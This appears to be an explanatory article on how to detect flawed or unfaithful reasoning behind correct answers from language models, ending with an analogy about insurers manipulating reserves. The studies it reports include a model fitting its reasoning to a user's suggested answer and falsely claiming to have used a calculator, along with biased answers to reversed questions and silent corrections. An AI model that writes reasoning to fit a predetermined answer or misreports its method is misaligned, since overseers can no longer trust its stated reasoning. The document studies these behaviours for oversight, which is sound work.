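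They trained the same starting model on the same problems with each reward and compared the two resulting models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the model trained with the answer reward got at least one right answer on about 58 percent of the problems, and the model trained with the rubric did so on 84 percent. Counting only right answers whose reasoning Gemini also accepted, the shares were 26.7 and 62.6 percent.

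The mix of flaws also changed. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more room for small mistakes.

The drop in miracle steps probably overstates the improvement, because the count leaves out flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, and this training does not discourage those flaws. Of the solutions that the small marking model scored ten out of ten, 17.6 percent were still flawed.

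One sound solution among 1,024 attempts is also little help in deciding whether to trust a particular right answer. For that, an overseer needs to know how often right answers come from flawed reasoning. In the sample that people labelled, the reasoning was flawed in 152 of 403 right answers (38 percent) from the model trained on answers and 153 of 457 (33 percent) from the one trained on rubrics. That difference could be chance. Training on rubrics let the model solve many more hard problems soundly, but about a third of its right answers still had flawed reasoning.

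### Flaws behind half of the right answers

Guo and colleagues found an even higher share, using olympiad problems and a strict rule. Their dataset has 204 problems: 86 from a preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, 62 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 56 from OpenMathReasoning, a collection that developers use for training. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards based on their answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience labelled the reasoning, and each label went through three rounds, each with a different expert.

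Of the 204 problems, 146 ask for an answer and the rest ask for a proof. The models got 117 of the 146 answers right, but only 58 of these had sound reasoning, so 50.4 percent were flawed. None of the 13 right answers to IMO problems had sound reasoning. For OpenMathReasoning, the flawed share was 42.3 percent. (The paper's introduction says 57.7 percent, but its results give that figure as the share of sound solutions.)

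The annotators sorted the flaws into guesses, circular arguments, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and other logical fallacies. Across all the flawed solutions, including those with wrong answers, 59.8 percent were logical fallacies and 34.1 percent were guesses. The other three types made up only about 6 percent, so a program that recalculated every equation would have found very few of these flaws.

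Their step verifier therefore relies on a model's judgment. It works like this:

1. A program cuts the solution into steps and merges very short ones with their neighbours.
2. For each step, a model receives the problem, the earlier steps, the step itself and the later steps, along with a list of error types. The list leaves out calculation errors.
3. The model decides whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It may use the later ones only to understand where the solution is going.
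4. The solution passes only if every step passes.

The main score is F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of flawed solutions flagged. With the small model Gemini 2.0 Flash, the method raised F1 from 75.9 to 83.4. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 when it read each solution in one go, but cost almost ten times as much.

Most of Flash's gain came from the list of error types. It scored 82.8 with the list alone and 73.7 with separate checks of each step alone, which is worse than with neither. Checking steps separately helped QwQ-32B much more. Its score rose from 52.9 to 66.7 with the list alone and to 74.3 with both.

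F1 is easy to score well on here because most of the solutions are flawed. A program that rejected all 146 answers would be right about 88 of them and score

2 × 88 / (2 × 88 + 58) ≈ 75.2 percent.

The published scores also include proofs and wrong answers, so they don't show how well the verifier finds flaws behind right answers in particular.

### Checking a trace against itself

A check that uses no judge takes less compute. It tests whether the equations in a trace are true and whether its numbers come from the question or from earlier steps. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, measured how well this works with Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, on the school word problems in GSM8K. The model got 27.8 percent of the test questions right on the first attempt.

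Only 32.9 percent of the failed traces contained a false equation that the program could find. In the rest, every equation was true. In the two largest groups of failures, together 47.5 percent of the total, the model correctly carried out a wrong plan or solved a question it had misread.

Hegde trained a detector on this kind of evidence and on the wording of the traces. It flagged 12 percent of the traces with a wrong plan and 18.3 percent of those with a correct answer. Between these two groups, a flag was therefore slight evidence that the trace had a correct answer.

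One of the traces that it passed answers a question about eggs. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so the daily income is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The model wrote:

- 16 × 3 = 48
- 48 − 3 = 45
- 45 − 4 = 41
- 2 × 41 = 82

All four equations are true. The trace uses every number in the question, and every later number comes from an earlier line. The mistake is multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, which makes no sense.

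These failed traces all have wrong answers, so an answer key would have caught them. The percentages can't be applied to traces with right answers or to much stronger models, but the explanation can. Checking a trace for internal consistency finds an error only if the error is visible in the trace, such as a false equation or a number with no source. If the error isn't visible and the answer is right, the trace passes both this check and the answer key.

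Hegde also tried checking a trace against the model's answer to a changed question. A program turns the trace into a formula with the question's numbers as inputs, changes one of those numbers and recalculates the result. The model then answers the changed question, and the trace passes if the two results match. When the price of an egg goes from $2 to $5, the formula from the egg trace gives 205, but the model answered 450, so the trace fails.

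Among the traces that this test could handle, 31.6 percent had a right answer, rising to 60.6 percent among those that passed. But it also failed 45.5 percent of the traces with a right answer, partly because the model often got the changed question wrong. The test also misses any mistake that the model makes on both questions, because the results still match.

A side result is more relevant to traces that reach a right answer through flawed steps. Hegde used the dataset's worked solutions to find the true answer to each changed question. When a trace had answered the original question correctly, its formula gave the true answer to the changed question 77.9 percent of the time. The other 22.1 percent may include methods that worked only for the original numbers and traces that the program misread, but the study doesn't separate the two.

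### Arithmetic slips in stronger models

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar arithmetic check to much newer models. Its 150 engineering problems are written as code that fills in new numbers each time and records every intermediate value of a correct solution. A program then recalculates each equation it can read in a model's response. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, because the correct value is 0.95263.

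Among the five models with the most accurate answers, the check flagged between 0.6 percent (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and 14.3 percent (Claude Sonnet 5) of the responses with a correct answer. The highest rate among all eleven models was 23.2 percent, for Qwen3-235B. A human expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags. The rates don't show which model is most careful, because the check can test more steps when a response writes out more arithmetic. It could read about 3 calculations per response from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 5 from Claude Sonnet 5 and 10 from Qwen3-235B.

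In a separate set of 300 responses from other models, experts found 178 wrong steps behind correct answers, and 175 of them were calculation slips. Guo and colleagues' olympiad solutions had almost no calculation slips, probably because exam-style engineering problems have standard formulas, so a model rarely needs to guess its way to an answer. Even though nearly all of the errors in the 300 responses were calculation slips, the automatic check and an AI judge together found only 36 percent of the wrong steps behind correct answers.

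Gull and colleagues also planted 60 errors that misstated a rule or formula but left every number unchanged. The automatic checks flagged none of them, and each of the four AI judges labeled at most about a third of them as errors.

The recorded intermediate values are more promising for finding errors that cancel, because they come from outside the trace and can be used to check it. A response with two wrong values that offset each other would usually fail to state the right ones. But a valid solution can also omit those values by taking another route. When experts reviewed values that the AI judge had ruled missing, they found in a third of their readings that the response didn't need them.

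### Errors that a later step repairs

Checkers also differ on whether to count a mistake that the model later fixes. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, have one model condense a long trace into a short solution that leaves out failed attempts and recalculations. A second model then looks for the first wrong step. They instruct it to accept a step if a later one revises it accurately and reasonably. They also told the experts who labelled its training data to pass imperfect steps that two or three sentences could fix.

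The physics study's first-false-step rule counts errors that were exploratory or later repaired. Without the eight traces whose errors were of this kind, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning would fall from about 16 to 10 percent.

These rules are part of the reason why published rates differ so much, along with the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the models:

| Solutions | Right answers with a flaw | What counts as a flaw |
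|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems (Guo and colleagues) | 50% | Any step that doesn't follow, including guesses and gaps |
| Four mathematics benchmarks, model trained on answers (Mang and colleagues) | 38% | Errors and gaps of the six types |
| Physics questions (Yeadon and colleagues) | 16% | Any false claim, even if repaired, but not gaps |
| A public set of training solutions (Wu and colleagues) | about 7% | Errors that remain, unless they are easy to fix |

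The lenient rule suits someone who only wants to know whether the argument supports the answer. Someone who plans to reuse an intermediate value needs the strict rule, because they might copy an incorrect value from the line where it first appears.

A second error that offsets the first can look like a repair, which is a problem for the lenient rule. When x changes from −827 to 73, a right value replaces a wrong one, as it would in a real correction. A real correction also has a valid reason behind it, so a checker that forgives repaired errors should require one. Condensing the trace first could make this harder, because the summary might drop the −827 as a failed attempt.

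The last row of the table comes from a study of 674,000 mathematics solutions whose final answers had already passed a check. Wu and colleagues ran their verifier eight times on each solution and flagged the 53,700 in which it reported an error at least six times. Experts agreed with 44 of 50 sampled flags, and applying that rate to all the flags gives the estimate of 7 percent. Developers train new models to imitate solutions like these, so flawed reasoning can spread from one model to another even when training does not reward final answers.

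### True equations and false premises

Of the 50 flags the experts reviewed, 19 were for solutions that had changed the problem or added a condition to it. A false premise like this can leave all the arithmetic correct, and a second false premise can then bring the answer back to the right value.

In the egg problem, suppose a model misreads the question and has Janet eat five eggs and bake with two. It writes 16 − 5 = 11, 11 − 2 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. Both premises are wrong, but every equation is true and the answer is correct. A program that compares the numbers with those in the question could still detect that the three and the four are missing. If the model had swapped them instead, so that Janet eats four eggs and bakes with three, no numbers would be missing. Only someone who checked what each number stands for against the question would catch the error.

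An estimation question may not contain the numbers used to answer it. In the distorted vehicle estimate, checking the multiplication finds no error, and Hegde's outside test can't run because the question has no number to change. A verifier that requires every step to follow from the problem would reject the doubled vehicle count, but it would also reject the true one, since neither follows from the question. To tell them apart, a checker needs a vehicle count from another source.

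## Reasoning written to fit an answer already reached

Both wrong premises in the egg problem could be honest misreadings. But a model can also start from an answer and choose a premise that leads to it, in which case the written steps are not evidence for the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic published an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the year before. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine without a tool. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and agreed with the user. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755.

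### Tracing a value back to its source

Nothing in the text shows where the 0.8 came from. To find out, the researchers looked inside the model:

1. They replaced parts of the network with a stand-in built from many small units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a particular number.
2. They worked backwards from the output to find which features had pushed the model towards it, and which words in the prompt had activated those features. The resulting map is called an attribution graph.
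3. They suppressed some of the features to check that the output changed.

The graph showed that the model's cosine value, 0.8, depended on the user's suggested answer, 4, and on the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. In effect, the model had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, it often chose a cosine value that fitted them. The news summary *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that, without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed only a guess.

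The user's answer was wrong, so an answer key would have caught this case. Suppose instead that the question asks for the result rounded down to a whole number, and the user suggests 3, which is correct. A model working backwards from 3 gets a cosine of 0.6, which is further from the true value than 0.8, but its final answer is correct. The multiplication is correct too, so only someone who looks up the cosine would find the error.

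Working backwards is also an ordinary skill. A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, compared the cosine case to how the model writes rhyming verse, picking the last word of a line first and then writing towards it. Working backwards becomes a problem when the trace presents the result as a forward calculation.

### What a forced ending looks like

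Reasoning written to fit a set answer sometimes contains visible signs of forcing. For *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 26,584 solutions to school problems, each of which had to reach a given wrong answer through one believable mistake. A judge model gave 23.8 percent of them the lowest mark, reserved for solutions that fudge the ending or contradict their own arithmetic.

In the solution that moved from 18 to 36, the model first wrote 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18, then wrote that this wasn't right and replaced it with 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36. The second line is the same calculation in a different order, and it also equals 18. In the solution that moved from 10 to 4, the model wrote 10 − 6 = 4, although there is no 6 in the problem. A program that checks equations and looks for the source of each number would catch both errors.

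Such a program misses other forced endings. One problem has a driver cover 120 miles in an hour and a half, with the first half hour at 60 miles per hour, and asks how fast the rest of the drive must be. The solution correctly reached 90 but then gave 60 as the speed for the remainder, on the grounds that the driver had already been going at 60. This forced step contains no false equation and no number without a source. The judge also accepted the solution, even though it had the correct answer and a description of this pattern.

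### Facts that change when the question is reversed

Models also distort facts when no one has suggested an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues asked pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer must be yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the Ajay River isn't south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked the reverse, it answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

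The researchers put each question to a model ten times. They flagged a pair if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other and if its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. Of 4,834 pairs, they flagged 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rate was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

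In many flagged pairs, the model changed a fact between its two answers. For example, it might give a film different release dates so that both answers led to the same verdict. For the typical model, changed facts alone accounted for about half of the flagged pairs.

Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out. A change in recall can't explain the pairs where the model kept the same facts but switched its argument, which made up 18 percent for the typical model. They also found that the model's internal state can be used to partly predict which answer it leans toward before the reasoning starts.

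At least some of the answers in every flagged pair are wrong, but the same lean towards no also produces correct answers. A reader who sees only one of these correct answers sees a true argument for it, even though the model might have answered no regardless of that argument. Asking the reverse question exposes the lean without an answer key. An overseer could check an estimate in the same way, by asking for the same component in a question where a different value would be convenient.

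The same researchers looked for unsupported jumps in solutions that reached correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. They confirmed at least one jump in 13 of 69 such solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 of 114 when it used extended thinking, and 2 of 172 from DeepSeek-R1. In one solution, Claude tried a single case, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out all the others.

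Claude seems able to recognise such jumps. When it reviewed its own solutions in a separate conversation, without extended thinking, it flagged 17 of the 21 faulty steps and only 88 of the other 1,240. So an inability to tell good reasoning from bad probably doesn't explain the jumps, though a model may miss a flaw while writing that it would notice on review.

### Silent repair

Some wrong steps never affect the answer because the model corrects them later without saying so. One problem asks how much earlier than Wayne Bernadette should leave to arrive five minutes before him, when Wayne's drive takes 4 minutes and hers takes 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that Bernadette must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives. In the next step it used 21 minutes instead, without ever withdrawing the 9, and reached the correct answer of 17 minutes.

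The table shows how often Arcuschin and colleagues flagged this in correct answers to MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, alongside the results for reversed questions.

| Model | Reversed pairs flagged | Correct MATH answers flagged for silent repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 1.14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 1.85% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 0.44% |
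| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 2.07% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 1.97% |

The two measures rank the models differently, so a model's low rate on one is weak evidence of a low rate on the other. No model had a silent repair rate above 0.12 percent on the easier GSM8K problems.

Even these low rates may be too high. The paper shows five flagged GSM8K solutions, and only two, including Bernadette's, clearly contain a silent repair. In another, the evaluator flagged a solution that subtracted a pear's price of $90 from an orange's price of $30, got −60, and explicitly used 60 as the difference, which is a sensible reading of the question. The evaluator also read only the text, so it couldn't determine whether a repaired value came from a fresh calculation or from memory.

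### Changing a step and letting the model continue

A more direct test is to change one written step, delete everything after it, and have the model continue. If the answer depends on that step, it should change. There are four possible results, and two of them have more than one explanation:

| Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The answer changes to match the altered step | The model used the step, or copied a result without checking it |
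| The answer stays the same and the text points out the mistake | The model checked its work and corrected it honestly |
| The answer stays the same and the text doesn't mention the mistake | The model recalculated without showing it, remembered the answer, took it from the prompt, or didn't need the step |
| The answer changes to something else | The alteration confused the model |

The 2024 study by Yee and colleagues shows how common the second and third results were in older models. They checked by hand that each altered number mattered, so that a correct final answer had to mean a recovery. These are their results on GSM8K:

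| Model | Number raised by | Recovered | Openly | Silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

GPT-4 usually corrected the mistake in its written steps, but someone who looked only at the answers would miss this and conclude that the steps had little effect on them. The "openly" column is broad, however, and includes cases where the model redid the calculation or wrote the correct value straight after the wrong one, without saying that anything was wrong.

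The silent recoveries don't prove that the model already had the answer, either. The question and the earlier correct steps were still in its context, so it could work out the right number again. GPT-4 recovered from 95 percent of errors in numbers it could copy from earlier text and 79 percent of errors in newly calculated numbers. When the wrong number appeared twice, the recovery rate was only 26 percent. A tester who alters a value should therefore alter every mention of it, because otherwise the model may recover just by detecting the mismatch.

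Asking Claude 3 Opus to notice and fix mistakes raised the rate at which it openly recovered from errors on GSM8K from 3 to 16 percent. Scrambling ten characters of the earlier text, without changing any numbers, raised its total recovery rate from 70 to 99 percent, but it recovered almost always without mentioning the error.

More recent models can reach the correct answer even when told to continue flawed reasoning. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, models received a student's flawed work with the ending removed and an instruction to continue it without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 still gave the correct answer in 70 percent of cases and the student's answer in only 22 percent. The small open model gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, gave the correct answer in 20 percent and the student's answer in 51 percent. The paper doesn't separate corrections the models stated from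 those they made silently. But as models get better at solving problems, an unchanged answer becomes weaker evidence that the model didn't rely on its written reasoning.

### When models adopt the altered number

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, found the opposite behaviour. After DeepSeek-R1 correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, they changed one digit of the product in its reasoning. Then they gave the question and the altered reasoning back to the model as its previous thoughts.

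The model worked through the multiplication again, and every line before the last was correct. Its running total reached 159,973,350,017,180, with 38,697,082 left to add. The sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote the altered figure, 159,973,389,714,262, which is exactly a million too high.

They also altered one digit in each of six word problems. Without a warning that the reasoning might contain errors, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong digit every time they gave an answer. OpenAI's o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. (These shares are converted from a published score that runs from 0.5 for full resistance to 1 for full adoption.) The sample is tiny, and DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer on half the problems. The warning helped DeepSeek-R1 a little but made o3-mini worse, which may be noise. As in the earlier study, models caught larger alterations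 more often.

The different setups probably explain much of the conflict. Yee and colleagues cut the text off at the altered number, so the model had to calculate what came next. Cui and colleagues left a complete solution in place, including the altered result, which had much the same effect as the user's 4 in the cosine problem. The answer changed, but the steps didn't produce it, because they added up to a different total. A tester therefore has to recalculate the final steps before concluding that a changed answer shows faithful reasoning.

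The same kind of test could help distinguish luck from steering in an estimate. A tester could raise the vehicle count in the distorted estimate from 1 million to 2 million and have the model continue from there. If the model reasons forwards, it should still write about 50 charges and 10 kWh per charge, which gives 1 billion kWh. If it is fitting its reasoning to an answer of 500 million kWh, it has to lower one of those figures, for example to 5 kWh per charge. Estimates vary from run to run, so the tester would need many continuations of both versions. None of the studies above tried this, so its usefulness for finding errors that cancel is an inference.

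### Deleting steps

Another common test deletes steps instead of changing them. For a trace with T steps, the score is

(1/T) × Σ |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except step i)|,

where P is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. If deleting each step lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.7, the score is 0.2. A high score is supposed to mean that the answer depends on the reasoning.

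Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared this score with human judgments from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of traces from four models. People had labelled 1,304 of the traces as faithful or unfaithful. For correct answers, unfaithful means that the model wrote the steps afterwards to justify an answer it already had. People gave that label to 107 of 789 correct answers (14 percent).

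The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The deletion test scored 0.349 on the 633 traces with all the necessary data, and 0.333 on only those with correct answers, so it tended to rate the traces that people distrusted as more faithful.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem fills in a missing step by itself, so removing the step barely changes its answer, whereas a model that can't solve the problem depends on the text it wrote to support the answer. The test by Yu and colleagues, which cuts a trace off early, is ambiguous in the same way, since an answer that is settled from the start may come from memory or from quick, competent calculation.

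A simpler method did better. GPT-4o-mini rated how unfaithful each trace seemed without seeing the reference answer, and it scored 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. The physics monitors did worse when the answer was correct, but they were built to detect false steps, and a trace written to fit an answer may contain none.

But the human labels are a weak standard. Two of the four models are closed, so the labellers can't have seen the computation behind those answers. They must have judged from the text, as GPT-4o-mini did, and they probably knew which answers were correct.

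Angdembay and colleagues therefore also built a set that doesn't rely on labellers. They collected problems that a model got wrong, asked them again with a hint at the correct answer, and kept the traces that switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. This produced 185 traces from Llama 3.1 8B and 70 from Qwen 2.5 7B. The deletion test again gave results in the wrong direction, scoring 0.389 and 0.251 on the multiple-choice problems where they could calculate it. But the models solved 59 percent of these problems when asked again without a hint, so some of the traces may contain real solutions. Angdembay and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which similar tests scored below chance on unfaithful traces that the researchers constructed.

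### Checks on the internal computation

A model's written reasoning may not show where a value came from, so some researchers train classifiers on the model's internal state instead. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* does this with Llama 3.1 8B. It builds an attribution graph for each step, measures properties such as the number of active features and how densely they connect, and trains a classifier to predict from these whether the step is correct.

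| Task | AUROC of the graph check | AUROC of the best other method | Correct steps flagged when it catches 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% |
| True-or-false logic | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% |

The last column shows that the check is far from practical use. Only 0.2 percent of the logic steps are wrong, so among 10,000 steps the check would catch 19 of the 20 errors but also flag about 7,900 correct steps. It also transfers poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on the word problems, below the best simpler method. One trained on all three tasks did about as well as the specialised classifiers on arithmetic and word problems, but scored only 0.652 on logic, compared with 0.759 for the specialised one.

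The graphs can also help explain an error. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. When the researchers switched off a highly active feature associated with multiplication, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147.

The check takes too much compute for routine use and needs full access to the model. It also predicts whether a step is correct, not whether the model chose the step to fit an answer. In the multiplication from *Process or Result?*, it might flag the last sum because the sum is false. It would miss a true step that the model wrote only to justify its answer.

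Angdembay and colleagues tried to detect that kind of step with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal state. They first had seven models justify a given correct answer and compared those traces with genuine solutions. The probes could tell the two apart in every model. But in the two models where the researchers could check the probes against the human labels, the probes did no better than chance at finding traces labeled unfaithful.

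Probes trained on the hint traces did somewhat better. In Llama, they averaged 0.616 on wrong answers and 0.555 on correct answers, though the second figure could be due to chance. A detector trained on traces that were fudged on request, such as the school solutions, may therefore miss cases where a model fudges a step without being asked.

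## Insurance reserves shifted between lines of business

The tests described so far check for signs of a bad step soon after the model writes it. In insurance, researchers can check estimates years later, once most of the claims have been paid. An insurer estimates the future cost of thousands of claims and reports how its estimates change as it pays them. Researchers can therefore measure the error in each component of the estimate and check whether the errors vary with the insurer's interests.

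### How an insurer builds the estimate

Customers pay for insurance in advance, and the insurer may not hear of a claim until years later, as with illnesses from asbestos. In the meantime it holds a reserve for unpaid claims, which *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) describes as a loan the insurer owes its customers. *In-House Provision of Corporate Services* (Weiss, Cheng and Lin, 2024) reports that from 2011 to 2014 these reserves made up 56 percent of the liabilities of US property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and legal liability.

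Insurers divide the estimate by line of business, meaning the type of insurance, and by accident year, the year in which the accident happened. Bertram Horowitz, Inc. (2013), a firm of actuaries, outlines the basic method for accident years. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Start with the claims that the insurer knows about from one accident year, say $60 million.
2. Scale them up to a final cost. If claims from earlier years grew by half after this point, the estimate is $90 million.
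3. Subtract what the insurer has already paid, say $50 million. The reserve is $40 million.
4. Do the same for every other accident year and add up the reserves.

Small changes in the growth rate have larger effects on the reserve. If claims grow by 60 percent instead of 50, the final cost is $96 million and the reserve is $46 million, 15 percent more. *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors* (Eastman, 2017) explains that actuaries generally recommend a range of acceptable reserves and managers choose the final amount. Managers can therefore raise one line's reserve and lower another's while keeping both within the recommended ranges.

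### Measuring the error in each part

US insurers publish later revisions of their estimates in Schedule P, a part of the annual statement that they file with regulators. The usual measure is

reserve error = Lₜ − Lₜ₊₅,

where Lₜ is the insurer's estimate, at the end of year t, of the total cost of a set of accidents, and Lₜ₊₅ is its estimate of the same cost five years later. Both figures include what the insurer had paid by year t, so that amount drops out and leaves the error in the reserve. A positive error means that the insurer set aside too much (over-reserving), and a negative one means too little (under-reserving).

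Here is an invented example with two lines, in millions of dollars. Workers' compensation pays for injuries at work.

| Line | First estimate | Estimate five years later | Reserve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to insured cars | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Workers' compensation | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 0 |

The total and pre-tax profit are accurate, but insurers also use these estimates to set prices. An insurer that priced next year's policies from the first column would overcharge drivers and undercharge employers.

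Offsetting errors also appear in real accounts. Weiss and colleagues illustrate the calculation with Nationwide Mutual, a large US insurer, at the end of 2006. The figures are in millions of dollars and rounded:

| Year of accident | Estimate in 2006 | Estimate in 2011 | Reserve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2002 | 3,587 | 3,746 | −159 |
| 2002 | 5,957 | 5,933 | +23 |
| 2003 | 6,115 | 6,086 | +30 |
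| 2004 | 6,339 | 6,263 | +76 |
| 2005 | 6,791 | 6,746 | +46 |
| 2006 | 7,074 | 6,919 | +155 |
| Total | 35,864 | 35,694 | +170 |

The total error of $170 million combines $330 million of excess with $159 million of shortfall. This much offsetting is ordinary and isn't a sign of manipulation. If chance alone had decided the direction of each of these six errors, the total error would typically be about $242 million (the square root of the sum of their squares). Each row also combines all of Nationwide's lines, so it may contain more errors that cancel.

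Lines of business can also offset each other across a whole industry. Insurance Insider US's *Year-end reserve review* describes how releases from workers' compensation reserves partly made up for shortfalls in general liability, which covers businesses against claims from the public. To tell whether an offset is deliberate or due to chance, a researcher needs to predict which components should be too high.

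### The pattern that each incentive predicts

One such prediction concerns tax. A US insurer can deduct its reserves from taxable income, but it must first multiply them by a discount factor, because it will pay the claims later. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes a factor for each line and accident year. For accidents in 2025, the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-13* (2026) gives 98.0 percent for damage to insured cars, where claims settle quickly, and 86.8 percent for workers' compensation, where payments can continue for well over a decade.

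With these factors, over-reserving car damage by $10 million adds $9.80 million to the deduction, and under-reserving workers' compensation by $10 million subtracts $8.68 million from it. The total reserve is unchanged, but the deduction is $1.12 million higher. At the federal tax rate of 21 percent, that postpones about $236,000 of tax until the insurer releases the excess. The line with the highest factor isn't always the best one to over-reserve, because an insurer can keep an excess for longer in a line whose claims settle slowly.

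The factor also differs between accident years. In the 2025 tax year, it is 86.8 percent for workers' compensation claims from 2025 but 82.2 percent for those from 2020, so moving reserves between years within one line also changes the deduction.

If insurers shift reserves because of capital rules, the pattern should be different. Under the risk-based capital system, US regulators expect insurers with riskier business to hold more capital, and the charge on reserves depends on an industry worst case for each line. If the charge were 10 percent for car damage and 30 percent for workers' compensation (invented figures), shifting the same $10 million from workers' compensation to car damage would reduce the charge by $2 million, before the formula's other adjustments.

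Some insurers may also smooth their income, shifting profit between years so that it looks steadier. Only the total reserve matters for this, because an extra dollar of reserve in any line lowers pre-tax profit by a dollar.

Let eᵢ be the reserve error in component i and dᵢ its discount factor. The errors change pre-tax profit by −Σeᵢ and the tax deduction by Σdᵢeᵢ. When the errors cancel, Σeᵢ is zero, but Σdᵢeᵢ is positive if the over-reserved components have higher discount factors than the under-reserved ones. A researcher can't detect this from the total, but can look for it if they know the discount factors.

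### What Goh, Kamiya and Lou found

Goh, Kamiya and Lou (2025) tested these predictions in *How do insurance companies manage reserves*. They expected insurers with a strong tax motive to manage reserves across lines of business and across accident years, and insurers with a strong motive to improve their capital ratio to manage them across lines. They expected no similar pattern from income smoothing.

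The data contain 45,197 observations from 2000 to 2012, each for one line of business at one company in one year, according to EIN Presswire's press release *Strategic Reserve Management in Property & Casualty Insurance* (2025). The regressions use fixed effects to remove differences that stay constant within a group, such as a company's consistent caution. They also use two-way clustering, which allows for correlated errors within two kinds of group. Without this, ten lines of the same insurer might count as ten independent cases.

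Goh and colleagues found that tax and capital incentives both affected the level of reserve errors and how the errors were spread over the components. *Strategic Reserve Management in Property & Casualty Insurance* (2025), an announcement from the publisher, KeAi, charts the tax effect in each year beside the IRS interest rate. The comparison is useful because the discount factors depend on that rate. At a rate of zero, every factor would be 100 percent, which would give insurers no reason to prefer one line over another.

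These results don't show that the errors cancelled. An insurer that over-reserved car damage by 12 and workers' compensation by 3 would have uneven errors, as a tax motive might predict, but its total would be 15 too high. To test for cancellation, a researcher would have to check whether insurers that over-reserve one line also under-reserve another more often than chance and shared causes explain. The results are also averages over many insurers, so they can't show which particular reserves someone distorted.

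The press release calls the findings "causal evidence" and mentions regulatory changes as part of the design. Fixed effects alone wouldn't justify that description, because insurers with a strong tax motive may differ from others in ways that change over time. KeAi's advice that regulators monitor how reserves are distributed instead of the total needs less proof. It makes sense if the distribution carries information about motives that the total lacks.

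### Mistake, weakness or manipulation

The main objection is that a reserve error may be an honest mistake. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes deliberate and accidental errors and that the two aren't easy to separate. Unexpected inflation, for example, could make many insurers' estimates wrong in the same lines at once.

Financial weakness is harder to rule out, because it can produce errors in the same direction as manipulation. US regulators screen insurers with about a dozen financial ratios and look more closely at any insurer with four or more outside the usual range. In research reviewed by Eastman, Petroni found in 1992 that insurers close to having a fourth ratio outside the range tended to under-reserve, and Gaver and Paterson reported in 2004 that insurers managed their reserves to keep the number of such ratios at three or fewer.

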